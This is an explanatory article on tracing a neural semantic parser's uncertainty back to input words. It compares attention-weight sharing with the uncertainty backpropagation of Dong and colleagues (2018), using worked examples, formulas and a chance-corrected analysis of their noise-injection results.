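# Can attention weights show which input words make a model uncertain? A comparison with backpropagation and gradients

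## Attention, attribution and uncertainty: the background

Uncertainty attribution is the task of finding which words of an input text make a neural network uncertain about its output. A neural network is a large numerical function whose parameters are fitted to examples during training. Uncertainty attribution matters in fields such as semantic parsing, which turns ordinary sentences into computer commands or database queries. For example, a user types "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday" and the parser produces a small program to do it. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) argued in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* that users need to know where such a system is uncertain, so that they can reword the request or answer a clarifying question before the program does something they didn't want.

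They compared two ways of tracing uncertainty back to the input. One spreads it over the words in proportion to attention weights, which the parser already computes. The other passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the words.

### From a sentence to an output sequence

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a word vector for each one. A word vector is a list of numbers learned in training (150 or 250 of them in the parser of Dong and colleagues). An encoder then works through the word vectors from left to right. At position $k$, it combines that position's word vector with its result from the previous position to produce a new vector, the encoder state $e_k$. Each encoder state therefore contains some information about every word up to that point. A decoder produces the output one token at a time, and its decoder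 state $d_t$ at step $t$ depends on the previous decoder state and the token it has just produced.

To pick the next token, the model computes one score for every entry in its output vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_m \exp(z_m)}$$

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

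### Attention as a soft alignment

Early translation networks of this type gave the decoder a single vector of fixed length for the entire source sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected a bottleneck there, and let the decoder draw on all the encoder states in different proportions for each output word. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 17.8 to 26.8. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the mechanism, and the semantic parser of 2018 uses one of their versions:

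$$r_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(d_t \cdot e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(d_t \cdot e_j)}, \qquad c_t = \sum_k r_{t,k}\, e_k$$

The dot product $d_t \cdot e_k$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way. The softmax turns the dot products into non-negative numbers that sum to one over the input positions. Each of these numbers, $r_{t,k}$, is an attention weight, the proportion given to input position $k$ in the mixture $c_t$. One further layer combines $c_t$ with the decoder state to produce the logits.

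Translation researchers already used word alignments, tables that pair each translated word with its source word, and attention weights looked like a graded version of these. Bahdanau and colleagues proposed reading each weight as the probability that a given output word is a translation of a given input word. Their plots supported this reading. For "European Economic Area", the large weights ran in reverse to fit the French order, "zone économique européenne". The researchers also saw an advantage in soft alignment. A hard alignment of "the man" with "l'homme" pairs "the" only with "l'", but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the next word, and their model put weight on both "the" and "man". Luong and colleagues later compared alignments from several of their attention models with human ones for 508 English–German sentence pairs. The soft-alignment reading lasted partly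 because the results were close to those of the Berkeley Aligner, a program built for alignment. The best attention models had an alignment error rate of 0.34, against 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner.

However, the weight at position $k$ multiplies an encoder state, not the word at that position. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, every encoder state contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the neighbourhood of its own word.

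The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, replaces this kind of recurrent encoder with many layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. Each layer has several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. Getting a soft alignment from a transformer therefore requires choosing heads and layers or combining their weights.

### Attribution and its target

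An attribution scores each input token for its contribution to a target, which is some quantity that the model computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as all-zero word vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that work on language models commonly uses a logit or a probability as the target. The target can also be a measure of uncertainty, since that is also a number produced by the model's computation.

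Gradient-based attribution starts from derivatives. The derivative of the target with respect to one input number is the rate at which the target changes when that number changes slightly, and the gradient collects the derivatives for all the numbers in a word vector. Software obtains it by backpropagation, the procedure that also serves in training: it works from the output back to the input and multiplies local derivatives as it goes. With $f$ for the target, $x_i$ for the word vector of token $i$ and $x'$ for the baseline, the usual scores are:

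| Method | Score for token $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$ |
| Gradient times input | $\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$ |

The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector, measures sensitivity. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity from saliency, the effect that the word actually present has on the output. For $f(x) = 3x$, the gradient is 3 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ the input adds nothing to the output, so gradient times input is 0.

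Both scores fail where the target has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input scores zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the function from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the slope in this example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half and the score is 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the target at the input and the target at the baseline. The method needs more computation (20 to 300 calls to the network, by their account), and someone has to choose the baseline.

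Relevance propagation also runs from output to input but hands back shares of a score. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the strength of the connection. Neuron $i$ then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Since the shares sum to one, every layer holds the same total. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the procedure to text classifiers, with the classifier's score for a class as that total.

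The relevance propagation rule needs no derivative, and it keeps signs. If a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1, the rule assigns those inputs 3 and −1. Shares based on absolute values would be 1.5 and 0.5, so the input that lowered the neuron's value would appear to have raised it. Bach and colleagues call that outcome unrealistic for many classification problems. The 2018 uncertainty backpropagation method nevertheless uses absolute shares. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the shares depend on the networks' internal structure.

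### Measures and sources of uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability that the model assigns to its own output. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why that can mislead: a network may assign a probability near one to an input far from anything in its training data. Their alternative makes use of dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. They leave dropout on after training, run the same input many times and look at how much the results differ. Under their mathematical analysis the runs approximate a Bayesian treatment, in which the parameters themselves are uncertain and each run uses one plausible setting of them. For an output token $a_t$, given the input $q$ and the earlier output tokens, the dropout variance over $F$ runs is

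$$u_{a_t} = \operatorname{Var}\{\hat p_i(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)\}_{i=1}^{F}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability in run $i$. Dong and colleagues used 30 runs.

Predictive entropy measures the spread of a single output distribution:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has probability one and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For two equally likely outcomes, it is about 0.69 using natural logarithms.

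Dropout variance and entropy can give opposite results. Dong and colleagues give the input "the flight is at 9 o'clock", which could mean 9 a.m. or 9 p.m. A model that assigned one half to each reading in every dropout run would have zero dropout variance and the maximum entropy for two outcomes. A badly trained model might instead give 9 a.m. a probability of 0.99 in half the runs and 0.01 in the other half. Each run would then have an entropy close to zero, but the variance would be 0.24, just short of the maximum of 0.25.

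These cases have different sources of uncertainty. One is the model itself, whose parameters are uncertain because of noise in the training data and randomness in the training procedure. Another is sparse training data, when the input contains unknown words or is unlike anything the model was trained on. A third is ambiguous input, like the flight at 9 o'clock, which remains a problem even for a model that estimates every probability correctly. The terminology is confusingly inconsistent. Dong and colleagues use "data uncertainty" for sparse training data, whereas *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for noise and ambiguity that no improvement to the model can remove, and puts unfamiliar inputs under model uncertainty.

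Hu and colleagues also warn that the kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in a working system, and the 2018 data support this. Dropout variance and entropy had a correlation of 0.78 on IFTTT, a collection of if-this-then-that commands, and 0.89 on DJANGO, which pairs English descriptions with lines of Python code. The number of unknown words correlated only weakly with dropout variance (0.31 on IFTTT and 0.28 on DJANGO). So a word with a large share of the dropout variance may be ambiguous, or the model may have learned it badly, and the user can't tell which from the score alone.

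### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a method highlights "9 o'clock" in the flight sentence, any English speaker will agree with the choice. That makes the explanation plausible, meaning that it matches what people expect or would mark themselves. It is faithful only to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

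Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with its help because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail on some inputs, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness by model, task or type of input instead of classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

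The flight sentence shows a general limit of word scores. It is ambiguous because it lacks "a.m." or "p.m.", and an attribution can only score words that are in the sentence.

### Mattering for the output and causing the uncertainty

A word can strongly influence a prediction without making it uncertain. In the flight sentence, "flight" may firmly establish that the output concerns a flight time, while only the hour is uncertain.

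A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model chooses between outputs A and B, where the logit of B is fixed at 0 and the logit of A is the sum of two word contributions, +3 from the first word and −2 from the second. The logit of A is then 1, its probability is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. With A's logit as the target and a baseline of zero, the attribution scores are 3 for the first word and −2 for the second. Removing only the first word lowers the entropy to 0.37, while removing only the second lowers it to 0.19. The second word therefore accounts for more of the uncertainty, although the first contributes more to the logit.

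Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the prediction, but their formula has no term for uncertainty. Researchers dispute whether the weights identify the important words even for the prediction. Bastings and Filippova, for example, object that attention weights describe one point in the computation, whereas gradients and relevance propagation typically cover the whole path from the input. Using attention weights to distribute uncertainty over the input words also requires assuming that the words that contribute to an uncertain output token are the ones that make it uncertain. A backward pass that starts from an uncertainty score requires the same assumption if it divides the score according to contributions to the prediction.

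## Two ways to trace uncertainty back to input words

Both of Dong and colleagues' methods start from a finished output and the dropout variance of each of its tokens, written $u_t$ for the token at position $t$. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5 in half of the 30 runs and 0.9 in the other half, $u_t$ is 0.04.

In these runs, dropout gives each number a 10% chance of becoming zero at four points in the network: the word vectors, the encoder states, the copy of the last encoder state that serves as the decoder's starting state, and the vector from which the parser computes the logits. A disturbance almost anywhere in the network can therefore raise $u_t$. But $u_t$ is one number per output token and doesn't show which input word raised it, so each method has to get that link from somewhere else.

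### Sharing out uncertainty by attention weight

The attention method takes the link from the soft alignment. If the decoder gave input word $k$ 70% of the attention weight when it produced token $t$, then word $k$ receives 70% of $u_t$. The score of a word is the sum of what it receives from all the output tokens, divided by the total:

$$\hat u_k = \frac{\sum_t r_{t,k}\, u_t}{\sum_j \sum_t r_{t,j}\, u_t}$$

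Take an input of three words and an output of two tokens, with uncertainty scores of 0.04 and 0.01. The attention weights are:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 ($u_1 = 0.04$) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 ($u_2 = 0.01$) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Word 2 receives 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.029. Dividing this by the total uncertainty of 0.05 gives a normalised score of 0.58. Words 1 and 3 get 0.18 and 0.24. These scores are an average of the two rows, with the first weighted four times as much as the second.

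After the dropout runs, this takes almost no extra computation, because the parser has already computed the weights. Dong and colleagues also used the weights on DJANGO to replace placeholders for unknown words. When the parser produced a placeholder, they replaced it with the input word that the attention weights aligned it to. This only requires the right word to have the largest weight, whereas sharing out uncertainty depends on the size of every weight, because it treats them all as proportions.

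### Passing uncertainty backwards in shares

Dong and colleagues built uncertainty backpropagation on two methods for image classifiers. One is the relevance propagation of Bach and colleagues. The other comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which uses "attention" to mean a map of the important image regions, not attention weights.

The last layer of the parser has one neuron for each entry in the output vocabulary. For every output token, the algorithm places $u_t$ on the neuron of the token that the parser chose. It then visits the neurons in the reverse of the order in which the parser computed them. Each neuron $m$ collects scores from the neurons it feeds, then divides the sum among the neurons that feed it:

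$$u_m = \sum_{c} v^{c}_{m}\, u_c, \qquad \sum_{p} v^{m}_{p} = 1$$

Here $c$ runs over the neurons that $m$ feeds and $p$ over the neurons that feed $m$. The shares $v$ are never negative. Their size depends on the operation that connects the neurons:

| Operation | Share that goes to $x_k$ |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layer, $z_i = \sigma\big(\sum_j W_{i,j} x_j + b_i\big)$ | $\dfrac{\lvert W_{i,k}\, x_k \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert W_{i,j}\, x_j \rvert}$ |
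| Addition or subtraction, $z_k = x_k \pm y_k$ | $\dfrac{\lvert x_k \rvert}{\lvert x_k \rvert + \lvert y_k \rvert}$ |
| Elementwise multiplication, $z_k = x_k\, y_k$ | $\dfrac{\lvert \log \lvert x_k \rvert \rvert}{\lvert \log \lvert x_k \rvert \rvert + \lvert \log \lvert y_k \rvert \rvert}$ |
| Multiplication by a constant, $z_k = \lambda x_k$ | $1$ |

In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The rule ignores the bias and the nonlinear function, and divides the neuron's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms in the sum.

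The two parent methods treat negative terms differently. Bach and colleagues keep the signs, while Zhang and colleagues leave out connections with negative weights. For the earlier neuron with a score of 2 and contributions of 3 and −1, Zhang and colleagues would assign 2 and 0. Dong and colleagues don't explain why they use absolute values instead, but Zhang and colleagues assume that neurons have non-negative outputs, and many values in the parser's network can be negative.

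Zhang and colleagues also describe the procedure as a random walk that starts at an output neuron and steps backwards, choosing among the neurons that feed the current one with probabilities equal to their shares. This description applies to the parser too, because its shares are non-negative and sum to one. The fraction of $u_t$ that arrives at a word is the probability that the walk ends in that word's vector.

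### Products and gates

The rule for multiplication matters because the encoder and decoder are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM keeps a memory vector and controls it with gates, which are neurons whose values, between 0 and 1, multiply other values. A gate near 1 lets a value through and a gate near 0 blocks it.

Dong and colleagues justify their rule with the example of 1/3 times 3, in which they hold that both factors contribute equally. The logarithms of 1/3 and 3 do have the same absolute value. The rule is the addition rule applied on a logarithmic scale, since $\log\lvert xy\rvert = \log\lvert x\rvert + \log\lvert y\rvert$. A factor close to 0 receives nearly everything, while a factor of 1 receives nothing. The latter makes sense because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The formula is undefined if a factor is exactly 0 or if both are exactly 1, so an implementation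 has to handle those cases separately.

Other researchers had already chosen different rules for products. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied relevance propagation to a translation model with attention and divided a product in proportion to the factors themselves. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for LSTMs that, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes it, gives the gate zero relevance. On a five-class sentiment task their relevance scores did better than a gradient-based method. The rules disagree considerably even on simple products:

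| Rule | Gate 1/3, value 3 | Gate 0.9, value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| Arras and colleagues | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.13 and 0.87 |

An LSTM updates each entry of its memory by adding two products: the old entry times one gate, and a new candidate value times another gate. If the old entry is 0.5 with a gate of 0.9, and the candidate is 0.25 with a gate of 0.2, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. The addition rule splits a score of 1 on the new entry into 0.9 and 0.1. The log rule then splits the 0.9 into 0.78 for the old entry and 0.12 for its gate, and the 0.1 into 0.05 each for the candidate and its gate. The network computes the gates and the candidate from the current word and the previous state, so their portions go partly to the current word. The old entry's portion continues to earlier words.

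When the scores reach the input, each number in a word vector has its own score. The algorithm adds these up for each word and normalises the totals to sum to one.

### The route through the attention step

The paper gives no separate rule for the attention step, $c_t = \sum_k r_{t,k}\, e_k$, and its other rules don't specify exactly how to handle it. The slides that Dong and colleagues presented in July 2018 show attention as a box between encoder and decoder, and the only formula for shares is the one for fully connected layers. The README of their code repository, *donglixp/confidence*, names the script that runs the backpropagation, `compute_metric.sh`, but doesn't describe the rules. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method exactly would have to take this step from the source code.

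The paper is consistent with two readings. An implementation could treat the attention weights as constants, so that each entry of $c_t$ is an ordinary weighted sum and encoder state $k$ receives a share proportional to $r_{t,k}$ times the absolute value of its own entry. It could instead treat the weights as computed values. The log rule would then give each weight part of the score, and the implementation would have to propagate that part back through the softmax and the dot products, though Dong and colleagues list no rule for a softmax.

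Treating the attention weights as constants seems closer to earlier practice. An attention weight acts much like a gate, and Arras and colleagues pass nothing to gates. Ding and colleagues count only source words as the context of $c_t$, although their attention weights also depend on the output words so far. But dropout disturbs the encoder states, which changes the dot products and therefore the attention weights, and this variation contributes to $u_t$. A backward pass with constant weights can't trace any of this variation to the words that made the attention shift.

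With constant weights, and encoder states whose entries are of equal size, the shares at this step are simply the attention weights. The three-word example can then continue from the encoder states to the words. Suppose that the shares inside the encoder are:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder state 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Encoder state 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

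The zeros are there because the encoder reads from left to right, so a state can't contain information about later words. The attention method stopped at the three encoder states, giving them scores of 0.18, 0.58 and 0.24. Word 1 now receives all of the 0.18, 60% of the 0.58 and 10% of the 0.24, or about 0.55. Word 2 gets 0.28 and word 3 gets 0.17. Word 1 now has the highest score instead of word 2, because the state at position 2 consisted mainly of information about word 1.

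In the real parser, part of the score never passes through $c_t$. The vector behind the logits is $\tanh(W_1 d_t + W_2 c_t)$, so some of $u_t$ goes to the decoder state $d_t$ and from there to earlier decoder states. The decoder starts from the last encoder state, so this part can also reach the input, by a path that the attention method leaves out. If 40% of the score took this path in the example and all of it arrived at encoder state 3, the word scores would become 0.37, 0.25 and 0.38, which would put word 3 narrowly first.

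Some of the score also goes to earlier output tokens instead of input words, because each decoder state depends on the word vector of the previous output token. The algorithm adds up only the input words' scores, and the final normalisation hides the share that went to earlier output. An uncertain token that depends mostly on earlier output therefore counts for less in the result than its $u_t$ would suggest.

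Ding and colleagues give examples where the words a translation system has already produced affect what it produces next. Their Chinese–English system translated a sentence about votes of confidence "in senate and house" but left out the house. At the step where the translation ended too early, the attention weights correctly pointed to "zhong", the word the system had failed to translate. Relevance propagation through the same network gave more relevance to the end-of-sentence marker and to "senate", which the system had just produced. In another sentence, the system repeated "history" several times, and the preceding output word "the" was among the most relevant words for one of the repetitions. These hand-picked cases show that attention weights can look sensible yet leave out much of what determined the output, but they don't show how often attention and relevance propagation disagree.

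Dong and colleagues ranked the parser's input words by injecting noise and found that uncertainty backpropagation agreed with this ranking better than attention did. Backpropagation also requires more computation, because the backward pass goes through every neuron involved.

### Relevance propagation without a gradient

The word "backpropagation" suggests a gradient, and surveys often class relevance propagation as gradient-based. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, includes it but notes that such methods do not strictly use gradients.

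The grouping has a mathematical reason. Consider a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and leave out the biases. In the signed rule of Bach and colleagues, the denominator for an active neuron $k$ is then equal to its output $a_k$. Dividing the rule by $a_i$ gives

$$\frac{R_i}{a_i} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{ik}\, \frac{R_k}{a_k}$$

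This is the chain rule that backpropagation uses for derivatives in such a network. At the output, relevance equals value, so their ratio starts at 1, as does the derivative of the output with respect to itself. The relevance of an input is therefore its gradient times its value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also concludes that gradient times input and a common version of relevance propagation are essentially the same method in ReLU networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this version is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient.

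Little of this equivalence holds for uncertainty backpropagation. LSTMs use functions that level off instead of ReLUs, and the shares are computed without those functions. For a neuron that computes $\tanh(2x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 4$, the two terms are 1 and 2, so the shares are one third and two thirds. The derivatives are about 0.020 and 0.005, which ranks the inputs in the opposite order, and both are tiny because the function is almost flat at that point. Gradient times input restores the proportion of one to two, but its values are also tiny. For products, gradient times input gives the two factors equal amounts whatever their sizes, while the log rule usually doesn't. Uncertainty backpropagation also takes absolute values, which removes the signs.

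The starting score makes a bigger difference than any of the rules. Ordinary relevance propagation starts with the value of the top neuron. Here that value is a logit, but the procedure starts with $u_t$, a variance from 30 other runs. Even in a ReLU network with signed shares, the procedure would only divide $u_t$ in proportion to each word's contribution to the logit. A gradient of the variance would instead measure how $u_t$ would change if a word vector changed slightly.

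### The same form with a different matrix

None of the formulas for the shares contains an uncertainty score. They contain only the network's parameters and the values of its neurons. So the fraction of token $t$'s score that reaches word $k$, which can be written $B_{t,k}$, doesn't depend on $u_t$ at all. With $r$ as the matrix of attention weights, the two methods become

$$\text{attention: } \hat u \propto r^{\top} u, \qquad \text{uncertainty backpropagation: } \hat u \propto B^{\top} u$$

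Both methods multiply an alignment matrix by the same list of uncertainty scores and differ only in the matrix. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result of their method is likewise linear in the starting signal, and that its backward pass is a product of matrices of shares, one per layer. In the three-word example without the decoder route, multiplying the two tables gives $B$ the rows (0.63, 0.30, 0.07) for token 1 and (0.24, 0.20, 0.56) for token 2. Averaging these rows with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the same 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17 as before.

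When the output is a single token, normalisation cancels $u_1$, so the word scores are just the token's row of the matrix, whether the variance was 0.2 or 0.0001. A token the parser is sure of and a token it is guessing would have the same explanation if their rows were the same. In longer outputs, the uncertainty scores determine how much each row counts, but not what it contains. Replacing dropout variance with entropy would also leave both matrices unchanged. Either method can still highlight the right word, for example when the parser is unsure of an hour in the output that depends mainly on "9 o'clock" in the input. That success would come from good alignment, because neither matrix contains any information about ambiguity.

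Neither method can show that a word made the parser more certain, because the softmax makes attention weights non-negative and the absolute values make the shares in uncertainty backpropagation non-negative. Suppose that in "the flight is at 9 in the morning", "9" adds 3 to the logits of both 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., while "morning" adds 3 to the logit of 9 a.m. only. The probability of 9 a.m. is then 0.95 and the entropy is 0.19. Without "morning", the two readings would be equally likely and the entropy would be 0.69. If the backward pass starts with the entropy on the neuron for 9 a.m., "morning" receives half of the remaining uncertainty, even though it removed most of the original uncertainty, because the two words contribute equally to that neuron's logit.

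Signed shares wouldn't solve this, because both contributions are positive. The competing reading, 9 p.m., affects the backward pass only through the size of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues partly solved a similar problem with images. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, their map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, so they subtracted a map for "not elephant" and set negative values to zero. The equivalent subtraction for the flight, 9 a.m. minus 9 p.m., would leave only "morning". This would correctly identify the word that decided between the readings, but it would explain the uncertainty in an even more misleading way, by attributing all of it to "morning".

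## The 2018 test of the two methods by noise injection

Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on two parsers, one for each dataset. The IFTTT parser learned from 77,495 small programs written by users of an automation website, who gave them descriptions such as "save instagram photos to dropbox". For each new description, it has to choose a trigger from 552 functions and an action from 229, and fill in their arguments. The DJANGO parser learned from 16,000 lines of Python code that software engineers had described in English.

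Both parsers made many mistakes. IFTTT outputs almost never match the reference program exactly, so the researchers split each program into the grammar rules that build it and calculated F1, which combines the share of predicted rules that are correct with the share of correct rules that the parser predicted. The IFTTT parser scored 50.1%. On DJANGO, 53.7% of the outputs matched the reference exactly, so for nearly half of the sentences, the two methods were tracing the uncertainty of a wrong output. *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (Yin and Neubig, 2017) had reported 45.1% on DJANGO for a similar sequence-to-sequence model and 71.6% for its own system, which builds syntax trees.

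### A reference ranking made with noise

Scoring the methods requires a list of the words that made the parser uncertain, which nobody has. Annotators can't work it out from the sentence, because it may depend on the parser's architecture and parameters. Dong and colleagues therefore made a substitute. They added random noise to the vector of one input word at a time, ran the parser and recorded the probability of its original output. They repeated this with fresh noise for each word and used the variance of the probability as that word's reference score.

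The researchers drew the noise from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. To measure the model's overall uncertainty, they added noise to the whole network, using a standard deviation of 0.05 and 30 runs. They give no separate settings for the reference ranking. At 30 runs per word, a 14-word sentence needs 420 runs, and they say they used noise only to evaluate the other methods because it requires so much computation. They define two kinds of noise, one that adds a random number to each entry of a vector and one that changes each entry by a random percentage, but don't state which one produced the ranking. Using dropout instead of Gaussian noise gave similar results.

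The substitute rests on the assumption that noise should affect only "genuinely uncertain tokens". The paper provides some evidence for this at the sentence level. Variance under noise correlated with dropout variance at 0.90 on IFTTT and 0.94 on DJANGO, and it was among the best single predictors of F1. But those figures concern which sentences the parser is unsure about, while the reference ranking has to identify which words within a sentence make it unsure.

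The measure of agreement is overlap@K, the fraction of the K highest-scored words that two rankings share. If a method's top four words are 7, 8, 2 and 3, and the noise test's are 7, 8, 3 and 4, the overlap is 3/4. The order within the top four and the size of the scores don't affect the overlap.

### Results and chance agreement

Uncertainty backpropagation agreed with the noise ranking more than attention did in all four comparisons:

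| Dataset | K | Attention | Uncertainty backpropagation | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFTTT | 2 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.27 |
| IFTTT | 4 | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.54 |
| DJANGO | 2 | 0.637 | 0.770 | 0.14 |
| DJANGO | 4 | 0.684 | 0.788 | 0.28 |

The smallest gap, on IFTTT at K = 4, amounts to about one extra correct word in every five sentences. The largest, on DJANGO at K = 2, amounts to a little more than one extra correct word in every four sentences.

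The chance levels in the table were calculated for this report and are not from the paper. If a method picked K words at random from a sentence of n words, each word in the reference list would have a K/n probability of being picked, so the expected overlap is K/n. The table uses the average description lengths given by Yin and Neubig, 7.4 tokens for IFTTT and 14.3 for DJANGO. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, counted 6.95 for IFTTT, which would make the chance level 0.58 at K = 4. The real level may be higher because sentences vary in length. If half of them had four words and half had ten, the average length would be 7 and K/n would be 0.57, but the average chance overlap would be 0.70, since any method scores 1 on a four-word sentence.

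Dong and colleagues summarise backpropagation's performance as about 80% agreement on the top four words (K = 4) in both datasets. After correcting for chance, however, backpropagation scores about 0.55 on IFTTT and 0.71 on DJANGO, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Attention scores 0.43 on IFTTT and 0.56 on DJANGO, so it also did better on DJANGO, although its raw agreement was higher on IFTTT.

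That fits Dong's argument in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Natural Language Interfaces with Neural Models* (2018), that attention weights offer little information on IFTTT because the descriptions align only loosely with the programs. He goes too far in adding that any interpretation method based on those weights will be equally ineffective, as attention still beat the estimated chance level. But Dong and Lapata had already found that attention contributed little to IFTTT parsing. Without it, the F1 of their earlier sequence-to-sequence parser fell only from 50.1% to 49.8%, while its accuracy on a set of questions about US geography fell from 84.6% to 72.9%.

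This makes attention a weak baseline on IFTTT. DJANGO should suit attention better, because its sentences often follow the code closely: "for every key in sorted list of user_settings" becomes `for key in sorted(user_settings):`. But backpropagation outperformed attention by even more on DJANGO, so loose alignment can't be the only reason attention did worse.

### The explanation from information flow

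Dong and colleagues' explanation is that attention often aligns words inaccurately, while backpropagation can also use the information that flows through the LSTMs. Two of their examples illustrate this. For "post calendar event to facebook", the parser chose the trigger "any event starts" but was uncertain about it because, as Dong explains, "any new event added" would also have been correct. Backpropagation highlighted "calendar event", while attention highlighted "to". In the other example, the parser turned "start is an integer 0" into `start = 0` and was uncertain about the output token "start". Backpropagation highlighted "start" in the input, while attention highlighted "is".

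In both cases, attention picked the word just after the one that seems relevant. A left-to-right LSTM would produce this kind of error because the encoder state at "to" also contains information about "calendar event". The decoder may have been using that information when it gave the position a large weight, and only backpropagation can trace the information to the earlier words.

The third example is less clear-cut. For "warn me when it's going to be freezing tomorrow", the parser was uncertain about the trigger, "tomorrow's low drops below", and the temperature, 0. Both methods highlighted "tomorrow". Backpropagation also highlighted "freezing", while attention highlighted "it's", which comes several words too early for the same explanation to apply.

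Dong and colleagues chose these examples, and a reader can judge only whether the highlighted words look sensible. The overlap scores are better evidence that backpropagation ranks the words more accurately, but they don't show why. Dong and colleagues could have spread the uncertainty over the encoder states by attention weight and then applied only the encoder part of the backward pass. If that had closed most of the gap between the two methods, the main problem would have been that the encoder mixes words. Without such an experiment, the improvement might equally come from the path through the decoder or the rules for dividing products.

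### What the noise test measures

Dong and colleagues don't analyse the noise score mathematically. The derivation below is therefore not theirs, but it needs only a standard approximation. Let $p(x_k)$ be the probability of the original output as a function of the vector of word $k$, with all the other words fixed. For a small noise vector $g$,

$$p(x_k + g) \approx p(x_k) + \nabla_{x_k} p \cdot g$$

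The first term on the right is constant, so all the variance comes from the second. If the entries of $g$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their contributions add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}[p(x_k + g)] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_d \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{k,d}}\right)^2 = \sigma^2\, \lVert \nabla_{x_k} p \rVert_2^2$$

Since $\sigma$ is the same for every word, ranking words by this variance gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient norm of the output probability. For example, if two words have gradient norms of 0.5 and 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise gives the output probability a standard deviation of 0.025 for the first word and 0.005 for the second. The noise test estimates this ranking from 30 runs per word, while ordinary backpropagation computes it for all the words in a single backward pass.

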